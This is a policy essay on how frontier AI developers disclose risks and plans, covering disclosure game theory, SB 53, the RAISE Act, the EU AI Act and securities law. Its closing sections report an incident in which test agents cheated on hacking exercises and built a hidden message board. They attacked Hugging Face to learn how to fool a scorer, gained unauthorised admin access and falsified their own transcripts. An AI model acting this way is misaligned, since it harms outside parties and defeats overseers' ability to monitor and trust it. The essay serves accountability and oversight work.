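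Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the firm learns its quality with probability *p*. It can publish what it learns or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Outsiders judge all silent firms alike, by their average quality. Informed firms publish if their quality is above a threshold, *t*, and stay silent if it is below. A firm exactly at *t* does equally well either way.

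At the threshold, publishing earns the firm an estimate of *t*, so silence must earn it the same, which means that the average quality of silent firms is *t*. The silent firms are a mixture. A fraction 1 − *p* of all firms know nothing, and their quality averages ½. Another fraction, *pt*, are hiding a result below *t*, and their quality averages *t*/2. For the overall average to be *t*, the amount by which uninformed firms exceed *t* must balance the amount by which the concealing firms fall short of it:

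(1 − *p*)(½ − *t*) = *pt* × *t*/2 = *pt*²/2.

| Chance that the firm is informed (*p*) | Threshold for silence (*t*) | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Suppose a developer's safety report doesn't mention a particular test. If outsiders think there was a 50% chance that the developer ran it, the developer can safely hide any score below 0.41, and in most cases a missing result means the test wasn't run. If they think the chance was 90%, the developer can safely hide only scores below 0.24, and about two thirds of omissions conceal a bad result.

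Outsiders could therefore get developers to publish more scores just by finding out which tests they had run. A public list of completed tests would raise *p* to 1 for every test on it, even if the list contained no scores. A list published before testing began would be better still, because the developer could not leave off a test that had gone badly.

In Dye's model, a firm always benefits from learning its quality, since it can hide bad news. But an AI developer may prefer not to know, because a bad result could oblige it to add expensive safeguards under its own rules, or give a court evidence that it knew about a danger. Outsiders should therefore ask for a list of both the tests a developer completed and those it decided not to run.

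The model fits some subjects better than others. Smith thinks it suits drug trials, whose results arrive at unpredictable times, but doubts that it explains silence about earnings, because a company almost always knows something about its own earnings. Similarly, a leading AI developer must have some idea of how well its models can hack. Outsiders can be much less sure whether the developer has searched its models for hidden loyalties to a particular person.

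Outsiders can sometimes detect concealment after the fact. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggests watching what managers do after investors learn bad news from someone else. If the managers quickly release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, they probably had it all along. If a developer responds to an accident by publishing a reassuring test from months earlier, outsiders should ask why it didn't publish the test sooner.

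### Making concealment unprofitable

Customers who don't care about an AI developer's missing test results won't punish it for leaving them out. A penalty can do this instead. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from concealment.

If a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a result and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it. If the chance is 50%, a penalty just above $100 million is enough. Developers that face less scrutiny therefore need larger penalties to deter them. The penalty can include lost customers and lost careers as well as any legal fine.

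This condition also changes the threshold in Dye's model. With *p* = 0.5, suppose that firms hiding a result face an expected penalty worth 0.2 on the quality scale, while firms that know nothing face none. The threshold falls from 0.41 to about 0.23. Even the worst firm will publish if the expected penalty reaches 0.5, which is what it would gain by passing as uninformed if every other informed firm published.

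Larger penalties cannot always make up for poor detection, because a company can't pay more than it has, and an executive who expects to leave soon may not care what happens to the company later. If a developer could gain $5 billion by concealing a problem and the largest realistic penalty were $10 billion, outsiders would need a better than 50% chance of catching the concealment to deter it.

### Claims that someone else can check

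A verifiable claim is a statement that someone other than its author can check against evidence. In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that AI developers should make more such claims and help build ways to test them, such as outside audits and better records of how they develop their systems. Grossman drew a similar distinction between a jeweller's statement of a diamond's weight, which anyone can check by weighing it, and a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which nobody can test until someone decides what "best" means.

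| Statement | What outsiders could check | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The founders hold a majority of the votes | The company's charter and share register | That there are no private agreements about how to vote |
| The model passed a safety test | The result, if they can run the same test on the same model | That the developer did not leave out worse results |
| The company will pause if a model is too dangerous | Whether the promise defines "too dangerous" and names who decides | That the company will keep the promise |
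| The company puts safety first | Very little, unless it explains what it would give up | Almost everything |

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats proof and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum, and many claims fall between them. For example, a company can lie in a prospectus, but doing so can be expensive. A developer can also move a claim closer to proof by making it more precise. "We tested the model thoroughly" is nearly useless, but "two outside testers had the final version for three weeks" gives a journalist something to ask the testers about.

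### Making intentions believable

Nobody can check today what a company will do next year. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want people to believe it only when it is true. If Susan wants to have dinner with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. If he believes her, he will go there, which gives her a reason to go too, and she wants him to believe her only if she is really going.

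Suppose that two AI developers each promise to slow down. If each would earn more by racing whatever the other did, the promises fail both tests. If each would rather slow down provided the other did too, the promises are self-committing, but a developer that secretly planned to race would still want its competitor to slow down. Farrell and Rabin report that Robert Aumann argued such promises are not credible, but they suspect that talking would help a good deal.

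Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause applied whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan's reason for dropping it was, in effect, that it was not self-committing.

A developer can make its promises more believable by arranging to lose something if it breaks them. It could place $1 billion with an independent trustee, who would give the money away if the developer released a model without an agreed outside test. That would be a strong commitment if an early release were worth $200 million, but not if it were worth $3 billion. A developer can also give someone else the power to enforce its promise. OpenAI needs the OpenAI Foundation's approval to change its mission, so its commitment to that mission is harder to break than a safety framework that a company can rewrite by itself.

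Expensive commitments can also make a developer's promises of restraint less believable. Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, make its plans to keep growing more believable than any promise to slow down.

Grossman's work on warranties suggests another method. It may be very hard to prove that a car is well built, but easy to see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is good can therefore promise to pay for repairs and expect the promise to cost little, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who won't. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms caused by its models. Accepting liability would be most convincing for harms the developer could afford to pay for, such as damage to a customer's data, and least convincing for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

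An expensive show of caution helps outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones only if it costs the careless ones more. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the classic example, in which education reveals a worker's ability because able workers find it easier. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $10 billion, and a long independent review would cost a careful developer $6 billion and a careless one $12 billion, because the careless one would have more problems to fix. Only the careful developer would agree to the review. If it cost each of them $6 billion, both would agree, and outsiders could not tell them apart. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model would be better evidence of caution if outsiders knew what it cost the company and what it would have cost a less careful developer.

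Concern for its reputation can make a developer keep its word without a formal commitment. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model in which sellers maintain high quality because they expect it to bring them future profits. A reputation that earned an extra $1 billion a year, starting next year, would be worth $10 billion today at an interest rate of 10%. But if it had a 50% chance each year of permanently losing its value, it would be worth only about $0.8 billion today. A developer that expects AI to transform the economy within a few years may therefore care much less about its long-term reputation than an ordinary company does.

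### Where the models fit AI companies badly

Disclosure models usually assume that everyone agrees which news is good. But investors may welcome a highly capable AI system that alarms regulators, so a developer might withhold a result because it is embarrassingly weak or because it is worryingly strong. Sobel notes that full disclosure depends on the speaker and listener ranking quality the same way. According to Smith, a firm may publish only middling results when good news might provoke someone to harm it. Outsiders who always took silence to mean weakness would miss the most dangerous systems. However, a developer that has to make one public statement to both investors and regulators has less reason to exaggerate in either direction.

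The models also assume that the speaker knows the truth. AI developers don't fully understand their own systems, which may behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. A developer could honestly publish every result it had and still mislead people about how safe a system was. Knowledge is also divided within a company. Engineers may know about a problem that the chief executive doesn't, and the person who writes a false statement may believe it because nobody told them otherwise.

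Unravelling, in which developers disclose because silence is taken as a bad sign, only happens if the audience notices the silence and can act on it. In Grossman's example, the buyer can pay less for an unlabelled box. Someone who lives near a data centre, or who worries about AI from another country, has no payment to withhold. Customers can switch to another developer, but many will choose the most useful model even if its safety report lacks detail. Large investors, business customers and governments are better placed to insist on seeing missing results.

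Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less often than game theory suggests. Smith reports that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' weak results and its shelved model fits this pattern.

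## What does the law make developers reveal?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and American securities law all require frontier AI developers to disclose information about themselves. None of them requires a developer to tell the public what it ultimately plans to do with AI. Developers must give officials some information about internal deployment, mostly in confidence, and they have few duties to identify their owners until they sell shares to the public.

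### California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify" what AI companies tell it. SB 53 followed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

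The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also cover the risks of using models internally. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers.

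A model that only employees use doesn't need a transparency report, because the law treats a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it for something other than testing or development. Instead, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger, it must alert the relevant authorities within 24 hours.

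The public cannot get these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will write an annual summary for the legislature and the governor that gives the number of serious incidents developers reported but does not name the companies.

Two provisions of SB 53 make voluntary statements more credible. The first bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. The second requires a developer that redacts part of a required document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing and are less likely to assume the developer had nothing to report.

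The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it, and so has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the highest risk level and to work with outside testers. The new framework omits the commitment to stop, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and mostly covers models released to the public. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in effect, but if California accuses it of breaking its commitments, it can now point to the weaker document.

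### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its wording matches California's law, including the definition of a critical safety incident, but developers get only 72 hours to report one. They also need the state's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The new office that receives these reports can write rules that require further disclosures, so it could fill gaps without waiting for the legislature.

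The larger difference is that New York requires developers to disclose who owns them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file an ownership statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a company that trades on a stock exchange must list only those who own at least 50%.

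OpenAI, which is still private, would have to name Microsoft and its other large investors. Anthropic would have had to name Amazon and Google if it had stayed private, but it listed its shares about six weeks before the law takes effect, and neither company owns close to half of it. The 50% test for listed companies could also miss Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta with a small minority of its shares, because the law refers to an "interest" in the company without mentioning votes. Securities filings reveal some of what New York's law leaves out, but they reveal least about non-voting stakes such as Amazon's and Google's.

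The public may not see these ownership statements. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to publish the owners' names. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's freedom of information law, but not ownership statements, so a journalist might be able to request them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Every developer that sells such a model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

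A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring advance notice of a plan, because a company usually knows how much computing power it will use before training ends. The notice goes to officials, and the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but that may come much later.

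Most leading developers comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk, and publish summaries of these only where needed to assess or reduce the risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, the model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or test other models. Signatories have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

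These duties mostly concern models that a developer sells or intends to sell in Europe. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research might have to tell the AI Office very little about it. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a developer to list its owners.

### Securities law

Securities law requires the broadest disclosure, but only from companies that sell shares to the public, and it lets them control the timing. A company can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially and doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. The SEC had Anthropic's draft for nearly five months before the public saw it, and the shares began trading less than four weeks later.

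OpenAI's IPO filing is still confidential. The company announced it on 8 June 2026, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it". According to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), OpenAI said it might wait a while to sell shares because some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. It had not yet published its earnings. Sam Altman published three goals that day: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal artificial general intelligence for everyone on Earth. A prospectus would have to explain how OpenAI expected to pay for goals like these and what could go wrong, and it would carry legal liability for material errors, which Altman's statement did not.

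Companies have more reason to be careful about plans in a first prospectus than in later reports. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts carry suitable warnings, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Buyers can also sue if a prospectus omits a required material fact. In most other company statements, silence alone isn't fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule an omission counts only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

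Even a prospectus can leave out facts about who is running an AI developer. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC about SpaceX's prospectus in June 2026. SpaceX had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, and most of xAI's co-founders left between then and late March. Elon Musk had also posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC said the prospectus mentioned neither the departures nor Musk's statement, and did not discuss whether SpaceX had checked if xAI was still worth what it had paid.

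SOC owned no SpaceX stock and had already criticised SpaceX's governance, and the SEC has announced no finding against the company. The filing did warn in general terms about changes in personnel, and investors could have read Musk's post. But the filing left out the fact that most of the founders had gone, which would have been much more useful than the general warning to anyone who wants to know who directs the work on Grok.

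| Law | Long-term plans | Internal deployment | Owners and controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duty | Public framework; confidential summaries of risk | No duty |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No duty | Public framework; confidential summaries of risk | Filed with the state: owners of 5% if private, 50% if listed |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice to officials of models that will cross the threshold | Confidential reports, mainly on models for sale | No duty |
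| US securities law, for companies selling shares to the public | Public, if important to investors | Public, if important to investors | Public: directors, main holders of voting stock and share classes |

### Do compute thresholds still catch the right models?

California and New York use computing power to identify the most dangerous models, but this no longer works well. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model.

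Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But it must publish transparency reports and report incidents only for models above the threshold. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. So Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without a transparency report, unless Kaplan left out some computing that the law counts, such as later rounds of training. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming competitor could use the same gap to avoid doing so.

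Engineers estimate the computing power used in a basic training run by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about half the American threshold and nearly five times the European one. The EU's lower threshold is only a temporary advantage. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users, which American officials cannot do under SB 53 or RAISE.

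Outsiders can't easily check which models are covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude had typically been too high, so a journalist who relied on them might have accused Anthropic of breaking a law that didn't apply. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether someone other than the developer could verify what they cover. Only the legislature can make the changes the department recommends.

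Bommasani and colleagues had warned that thresholds are imperfect and that governments might have to change what the thresholds measure as well as the number. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies by how much they spend on AI research instead. A spending rule would cover all of a leading developer's models, including internal ones, and auditors already check company accounts. The rule could miss a small company that cheaply copied a larger one's methods, so a government would still need the power to add a particularly capable model by name.

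### Penalties and revenue

SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, took in $1 million about every 80 seconds. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to file its ownership statement, or files a false one, faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Even if California were certain to catch a violation, a $1 million penalty would by itself deter only concealment worth less than $1 million to the developer.

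The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For Alphabet, 3% would be about $12 billion. A company with $20 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for each violation of California's SB 53.

Investors can claim even more over a misleading prospectus. Buyers in a public offering can recover their losses up to the price they paid. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its offering, so its liability could in theory be tens of thousands of times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Investors would have to show that the missing facts were material and that they had lost money. People endangered by an AI model who owned no shares would get nothing from such a claim.

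### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating should have triggered protections against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its framework required those protections only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

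Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported OpenAI's denial. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was embarrassing because a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The state attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty had become public by early December. The case shows how hard it is to hold a company to rules it wrote itself. An unclear promise protects the developer because the state has to prove what the promise meant.

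SB 53 did not produce an official report on the most serious known incident. After about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a state emergency official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This arguably fits OpenAI's agents, which had escaped their isolated test environment and passed messages through a hidden channel. But OpenAI could dispute whether the agents had deceived anyone, or how much they had raised the risk. LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether such an attack would trigger the reporting rules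 in California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar law.

Even if the rules had applied, the deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered what had happened, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the attack even though the state didn't consider it reportable. In August it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), by amending the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho (2026,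 *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*) that narrowing the legislation had been a mistake.

A coalition of 15 other states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California went further and sued on 16 November. The front page of its complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

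The lawsuit has already revealed loss-of-control incidents that SB 53 did not. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but readers of OpenAI's public account would have thought such failures were about a third as common as the company knew they were. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

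In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI developer faces. The second point has some merit, because other developers' models have also broken into outside systems, but it doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

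California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants' penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one. An appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in an earlier case under the same law, over misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

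Developers can also fight disclosure laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to describe their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets, but the redactions also make their disclosures less informative.

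### What developers published before these laws

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures how much companies disclosed before the American rules took effect. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published its third edition in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each had built its main model, what the model could do, and how people used it. Some companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the rest.

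The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95. Among the companies near the frontier, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happened after release. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added several secretive companies, so the fall in the average exaggerates how much individual companies changed. But Meta's own score did fall sharply, from 60 to 31.

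The index measures how much a company publishes, and the researchers did not check whether the published information was true. It also focuses on models that customers can use. A developer could score well while revealing little about its unreleased systems, its plans or its owners. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence that it is more open on those subjects.

### A proposal for reports on internal deployment

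SB 53 and RAISE require summaries of the risks from internal use but don't specify what the summaries must contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions in four categories, and they also suggest ways to limit the harm from answering them.

| Subject | What a developer would report | Main risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how much computing power they use | Competitors learn about a new model early and speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and publish later, in rounded or relative figures |
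| Use | What tasks the models do, and for how long without human direction | Competitors learn how the company works | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models, and whether it has tried to defeat the monitoring | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid detection | Publish training methods but share details of monitoring only through secure channels |
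| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, and how staff respond to incidents | Embarrassment over weak procedures | Let outsiders review the procedures in confidence |

A developer unwilling to answer every question could start with four. Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how would it respond to them? How far ahead of its public models are its internal ones in important areas? What safeguards does it have? What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review?

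The question about safeguards might have exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026. The company later admitted that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A general statement that OpenAI monitored its agents would have been accurate but would not have revealed this gap. Regulators would need to know what share of internal activity, including tests, the monitoring covered.

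Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could not verify the reports without access to the models, but argue that developers would have little incentive to mislead because their written answers could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, because a company can mislead people by reporting only some of its incidents, and a written record deters this only if someone eventually finds the rest. It is also hard to spare developers embarrassment, since the facts that would damage them most are often the ones regulators most need. Confidential reports to a regulator would still be a large improvement on SB 53's vague summaries, because an official who received answers to the same questions every 90 days would notice when one changed or disappeared.

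### What federal bills would add

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose their plans or internal models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals were under discussion early that month: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish government evaluations of frontier models and let officials block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

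The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so officials would learn about the release before the public did. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would do the most to reveal internal deployment, because the evaluators would not have to rely on the company's own summary. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm their models caused to outsiders through unintended actions, and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grew.

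Transformer's account of the bills mentions no new duty to identify investors or other controllers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher.

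## What would independent scrutiny require?

No American law yet places outside evaluators inside AI companies, so outsiders can study a developer's unreleased models and internal records only if the developer agrees or a court orders it. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

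Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release, which is not enough to judge the company that built it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise when staff use a model internally, long before its release. Many of these dangers also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

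### What an assessor needs

One way to work out what an assessor needs is to ask how a developer with something to hide could stop an honest assessor from finding it.

An assessor needs access to the developer's models, records and staff, and the developer could withhold any of them. Running a model shows what it can do now, but the assessor needs records to find out what it did earlier, and may need help from someone who worked on the system to understand them. Staff can also mention problems that the assessor didn't know to ask about. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour.

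The developer could also hand over a flattering selection of records. If a fraction *f* of its transcripts show misconduct and the assessor reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad transcript is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the transcripts are bad, an assessor who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding one, and an assessor who reads 300 has a 95% chance. If the developer picks the 300, the chance could be zero. Assessors therefore need to draw their own samples from the complete set of transcripts.

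Even complete access is of little use if the developer limits what assessors can ask. An assessor who may ask only whether a model passed its safety tests will not discover that nobody monitored the model during those tests. Assessors need to be free to add questions as they learn more.

A developer could also influence the assessor's judgement by paying well and hinting at further work, or by hiring the assessor's best staff. Assessors who depend on one company for money, access or their next job have a reason to judge it leniently, even if nobody asks them to.

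Some secrecy is legitimate, and developers will refuse deep access unless the assessor can keep their secrets. But a developer that decides for itself what is secret can also label embarrassing findings secret and remove them. The assessor needs the right to publish its conclusions and to tell readers when missing evidence weakens them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

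Finally, the findings must go to someone who can act on them, such as a regulator or a board committee that can stop a release. Otherwise the developer can ignore the findings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of these requirements so far is METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some exercises were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in.

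METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. They could install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory, where they noticed traces of other agents' activity. They turned part of it into a message board by using messages as folder names. One agent reacted to the discovery with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

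Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they were reluctant to submit them. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they feared, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

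The timeline below combines METR's findings with Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin to use an unauthorised message board |
| 26 June | A model gains administrator access to Artifactory, for the first time according to OpenAI |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
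| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board they later use to plan the attack |
| 11 July | Agents begin to attack Hugging Face; about 700 eventually take part |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| By 19 July | Agents have administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems |
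| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an investigation |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report |

### What METR could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

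OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the board for other purposes. When METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, since METR had no power to demand it.

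OpenAI had already announced that its models had escaped and broken into another company. METR gave the public an outsider's explanation of why, based on the agents' reasoning. It found about 1,200 agents on the board and showed how they had organised themselves. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR checked, they made it look as though they had run a different command. These were small, obvious tests, but developers rely on such transcripts to supervise their agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week. That report drew partly on METR's work, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

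### What METR could not determine

METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would behave the same way again or do something worse.

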